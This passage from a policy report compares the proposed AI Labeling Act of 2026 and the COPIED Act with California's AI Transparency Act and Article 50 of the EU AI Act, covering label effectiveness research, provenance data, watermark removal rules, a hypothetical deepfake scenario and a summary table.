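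That last difference is small and only just statistically significant. The researchers also had to write new captions for the true posts with AI images, because they could not find enough real ones. Even so, the study is direct evidence for the critics' concern about unlabeled fakes, and it suggests that a labeling law could shift some deception from AI images to old photographs with false captions. Of the participants who saw labels in the study, 75.7% still said they would like them on real platforms.

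Both studies used images, which the 2026 bill covers. Labels on text may have less effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. Telling them that AI had written a message did not make it significantly less persuasive. The loss of the text requirement therefore seems less harmful to efforts to prevent manipulation, though the finding doesn't address the Authors Guild's point that readers may simply want to know whether AI wrote what they are reading.

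Schatz's bill requires a label saying only that AI generated the image, which is legally safer than adding a warning but probably less effective. Wittenberg and colleagues got their largest effect, 0.34 standard deviations, from a label that also said the image could mislead people. To add that warning, a software company would have to judge how people might use a picture it has only just generated, and the label would be harder to defend in court as a purely factual disclosure.

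The bill would have its working group, which must include consumer psychologists or similar experts, research how labels affect people's behavior.

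## How does the bill compare with the COPIED Act, California's law and the EU AI Act?

Of these four measures, only Schatz's bill would require the AI company to put a visible label in a picture or video. The COPIED Act, a rival Senate bill, would let users attach hidden provenance data but would not require anyone to add a visible label. California requires AI companies to add hidden data, and from January 2027 it will require large platforms to show that data to users. The European Union also requires AI companies to add hidden marks, but it makes whoever uses the AI to create a deepfake responsible for the visible label. China's rules, in force since September 2025, are closer to Schatz's bill because they require both visible labels and hidden metadata, but they also cover text.

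### The COPIED Act

Maria Cantwell introduced the COPIED Act on July 11, 2024 with Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn and New Mexico Democrat Martin Heinrich. Music, entertainment and journalism groups supported it, but it was unlikely to pass in that Congress, according to Mintz's *Bipartisan Group of Senators Introduce Bill to Address AI Deepfakes* (2024). It lapsed, and the same three senators reintroduced it on April 9, 2025. LegisLetter's *S. 1396* (2025) lists the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee that day as the latest action. It had therefore been in committee for more than a year when Schatz introduced his 2026 bill, and both bills face the same January 3 deadline.

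The U.S. Senate's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025), or COPIED Act, would apply to commercial tools for making AI content and to those for making or heavily editing any creative work, which would probably include ordinary photo editors and music software. Starting two years after enactment, these tools would have to let users attach provenance data to what they make. If a user did, the company would have to take reasonable steps to make the data machine-readable and hard to remove.

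That choice suits a photographer who wants credit for a picture but does little for viewers, since someone who makes a fake to deceive people has no reason to attach data that exposes it. The bill also does not require a chatbot notice.

The COPIED Act is mainly meant to protect creators. A company could not knowingly use a work that carries provenance data to train a commercial AI system, or to generate AI content, without the owner's express consent. It would also have to follow the owner's terms, including any on payment. These rules would also apply if the company knew, or should have known, that someone had illegally removed the data. Owners could sue for compensatory damages and legal costs. In the Senate Commerce Committee announcement, Cantwell said the bill would put creators "back in control of their content".

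This is much closer than Schatz's bill to the consent, credit and compensation that music groups called for in 2023. But the COPIED Act would protect only works that have provenance data attached, or that had it until someone illegally removed it. A novelist whose books have circulated for years as plain text would gain nothing from the training rule until the data were added, and copies without it would still circulate. AI developers would probably also resist the rule more than a labeling duty, because it affects what they can train their systems on.

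Both bills rely on NIST for technical standards. The COPIED Act would have the agency's head set up a partnership with industry to develop voluntary standards for watermarks, provenance data and detection. The head would also run prize competitions with two other federal research agencies. Companies would only have to consider the standards, but Schatz's bill would require their disclosures to conform to or work with them. The COPIED Act handles timing better, because its two-year delay would give NIST a chance to finish the standards before the duties began.

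The two bills also ban different kinds of tampering. Schatz's bill would ban selling tools that strip or forge AI data, but its anti-circumvention rule would not ban removal itself. The COPIED Act has no separate ban on selling such tools. It would ban removal, but for most people only when the removal furthers an unfair or deceptive practice in commerce. An online seller who strips the AI data from a fake product photo would break that ban, but someone who strips it from a political fake with no commercial purpose probably would not.

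The COPIED Act would also prohibit platforms with at least $50 million in annual revenue, or 25 million monthly users for three months of the previous year, from removing provenance data from any content, except for research into their own security. This would protect the data attached to a genuine news photograph, while Schatz's bill would ban platforms from removing disclosures only from AI content. But the COPIED Act would not require platforms to show the data to anyone.

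The two bills have few conflicts, and Cantwell could combine them if she becomes chair of the committee. Schatz's bill would require AI content to carry a disclosure, and hers would protect records on everything else. The training rule would be the hardest part to keep.

Two simpler bills from 2023 focused on the disclosure itself. A House bill from New York Democrat Ritchie Torres would have required a fixed disclaimer on all generative AI output, and Pete Ricketts's Senate bill would have required a watermark that met standards set by federal regulators.

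### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed the *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942) in 2024 and has amended it in each of the two years since. The law was originally due to take effect on January 1, 2026. *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed that to August 2, 2026 and added duties for platforms, sites that host AI models, and makers of cameras and phones.

The version that took effect in August applied to companies whose generative AI systems were open to the public in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. These companies had to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users the option of a visible label, and provide a free tool for detecting content from their systems. Less than two months later, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, which took effect at once and abolished the million-user threshold and the requirement to offer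 a visible label, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. A start-up with a few hundred users now has the same basic duties as the largest AI companies.

The legislature gave its reason in the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), where it found that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust in content. Schatz's bill could produce such conflicts because it requires both kinds of disclosure. For example, someone might paste an "AI-generated" label onto a genuine photograph whose signed data identify the camera. His bill would ban doing this to deceive people, but a viewer would still have to work out whether to believe the label or the data.

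California's hidden disclosure must name the provider and the system, give the time and date, include a unique identifier, and record whether the system created or altered the content. Where technically feasible, it must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. The requirement covers all AI-made or AI-altered images, video and audio, except for minor changes such as cropping or color correction, but it does not cover text.

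A cartoon therefore needs the same hidden data as a fake news photograph, and a company doesn't have to guess what a reasonable person would think of either, which makes the rule simpler than Schatz's test for covered content. California's rule can be broad because people see the mark only if they look for it. A visible label on every cartoon would be much more intrusive, which is a good reason for Schatz's bill to have a narrower definition.

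The free tool, which SB 1000 renamed a "disclosure verification tool", lets people check content by uploading a file or pasting a link. Each company's tool has to recognize only that company's content, so a viewer might need to try several unless companies use a provision that lets them send people to a shared third-party tool.

GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) gives the current text of platforms' duties to inform viewers, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 1000. From January 1, 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data, show clearly whether it identifies content as AI-made or captured by a camera, and let users inspect it. They also may not knowingly remove the data where keeping it is technically feasible. These duties apply only to data that follow or work with a widely adopted standard, so a platform could ignore a company's proprietary watermark.

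California's rules cover social media, file-sharing services, search engines and services that can message more than 100 users at once, if they have more than two million monthly users. The thresholds in Schatz's bill are much higher, so California's rules will cover many services that his bill would not.

The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among the new protections. This appears to refer to AB 2713, whose ban applies only to large platforms. Neither AB 2713 nor SB 1000 bans ordinary users from removing a mark or businesses from selling software that does so. Schatz's bill would go further than California's act on this point.

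California's law goes further than Schatz's bill on models that people can download. From 2027, a site that hosts them may not knowingly offer a generative AI system that doesn't place the required disclosures. This could at least make ready-made models that don't label their output harder to find. Schatz's bill has no equivalent rule and doesn't cover cameras. In California, new cameras, phones and voice recorders sold from 2028 will have to embed provenance data by default, as far as feasible, which could help people prove that a recording is real.

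Schatz's 2026 bill dropped the duty to cut off business customers who disable disclosures, and California has softened its own version. California's law now gives an AI company 72 hours after learning that a customer has disabled disclosures to end the customer's license or send a warning. A customer that gets a warning has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the customer does neither, or fails to report, the AI company must inform the state attorney general.

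California's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day is a separate violation. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that private citizens cannot sue. If a court counted one violation a day, a year of noncompliance would cost about $1.8 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. Breaking the labeling rules in Schatz's bill would bring FTC penalties, which can exceed $50,000 for each knowing violation.

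### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets transparency rules for providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Providers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic images, video, audio and text. They must also make sure chatbot users are informed that they are dealing with AI. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish on matters of public interest.

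The EU AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. An advertising agency that makes a deepfake has to label it, but a teenager who makes one for fun does not. Schatz's bill avoids this gap by requiring the software company to add the label, whoever the user is.

If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic or satirical work, Article 50 lets the deployer disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment, such as in the credits. Schatz's bill has no such exception. Article 50 also exempts AI text from the visible label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That would exempt many newspapers and publishers, so the EU rule would only partly satisfy the Authors Guild, which wants readers to know when a machine wrote something.

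The EU's rules took effect on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market before then had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks, while newer ones had to comply immediately, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The extra time came from a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) says appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24. The extension did not cover chatbot notices or deepfake labels. Nobody has to mark content generated before August 2, though COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommends doing so where feasible.

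The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice on June 10, nearly two months before the duties began, and followed it with guidelines on July 20. Once the Commission and the EU's AI Board approve the code as adequate, companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission (2026). Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Schatz's safe harbor is similar, but his bill gives the FTC no deadline for naming the standards.

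In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the chairs of the group that drafted the code's marking rules said that California's law had helped them and that the two sets of rules were aligned. They spoke before SB 1000, but that law kept the hidden disclosure, so the rules are probably still aligned. A large AI company that operates in both California and the EU already has to build most of what Schatz's machine-readable disclosure would require. The visible label would be the main new burden for the company and the main new benefit for viewers.

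The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the rules on August 2, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. There appears to be no public record yet of a fine under Article 50, but it is too early to conclude much from that because the marking duty has covered older systems only since December 2.

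### A fake explosion under all four

Suppose both Senate bills have become law and California's platform rules have taken effect. Someone uses a large company's video generator to make a photorealistic clip of an explosion at the Pentagon. A second person runs the clip through a converter that removes its metadata, then reposts it on a large social network as real news.

Under Schatz's bill, the clip would still have its visible label, because removing metadata doesn't change the picture. The network wouldn't have to add a notice unless another machine-readable disclosure, such as a watermark, remained after the conversion. The person who reposted the clip would be liable if they knew it was AI-made and profited from distributing it without the required disclosure. A caption such as "filmed from my office this morning" might also count as false provenance information. Otherwise, they probably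 wouldn't have broken any rule.

Under the COPIED Act, the clip would have provenance data only if its maker had chosen to include it. Removing that data would be illegal only if it furthered a deceptive commercial practice. The network would have no duty to tell viewers anything.

California's law would require a hidden disclosure that is, as far as feasible, extraordinarily difficult to remove. A company that relied only on metadata would have trouble defending that choice, because a common file converter can delete metadata. If a clip's watermark survived, a suspicious viewer could identify the clip with the company's free tool, but only if they guessed which company to try. A social network would have to flag the clip only if the watermark followed a widely adopted standard. The law has no penalty for someone who reposts the clip.

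The EU would also require the company to mark the clip. A political consultancy that made it would have to label it visibly, but a private individual would not. The person who reposted it probably wouldn't count as a deployer, because they didn't use the AI system. Article 50 places no duties on the network, but the EU regulates large platforms mainly through a separate law, the Digital Services Act.

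The outcome changes if the network itself removed the metadata on upload. Schatz's bill would prohibit that, and so would the COPIED Act if the maker had attached provenance data. California's law would prohibit it if the network acted knowingly and could feasibly have kept the data, but Article 50 of the EU AI Act would not.

In the original case, only Schatz's bill would let someone scrolling past the clip count on seeing a label, and even that depends on where the label is. A small mark in the corner is easy to crop out. A mark across the middle would be much harder to remove, but it would ruin the clip for a filmmaker with an honest use for it.

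The main rules compare as follows, as of December 5, 2026:

| | AI Labeling Act of 2026 | COPIED Act | California AI Transparency Act | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | AI providers, chatbot operators and large platforms; everyone under the anti-circumvention rule | Makers of commercial AI and creative tools; large platforms; anyone who trains commercial AI on marked works | AI providers of any size; large platforms and model-hosting sites from 2027; device makers from 2028 | AI providers and professional users |
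| Content | Realistic images, video and audio whose meaning AI has materially changed | AI content and creative works, including text | AI images, video and audio, except minor edits | AI images, video, audio and text |
| Visible label | Provider embeds it; platforms flag disclosed content | None | Platforms show provenance data from 2027 | Professional users label deepfakes and some text |
| Machine-readable disclosure | Compulsory | Only if the user chooses it | Compulsory | Compulsory |
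| Chatbot notice | Yes | No | Not in this act | Yes |
| Platform duties | Flag content, keep disclosures, counter the liar's dividend | Keep provenance data | Detect, show and keep provenance data from 2027 | None |
| Ban on removal | Platforms only; separate bans on false disclosures, some paid distribution and circumvention tools | Platforms; others if it furthers commercial deception | Large platforms, if knowing, from 2027 | None |
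| Enforcement | FTC; US and state attorneys general; harmed providers and platforms | FTC; state attorneys general; content owners | State attorney general; city attorneys; county counsels | AI Office and national authorities |
| Penalties | FTC penalties; for circumvention, up to $2,500 per act or $25,000 per violation | FTC penalties; compensatory damages | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
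| Status | In Senate committee | In Senate committee | In force since August 2, 2026 | In force since August 2, 2026; marking by older systems since December 2 |
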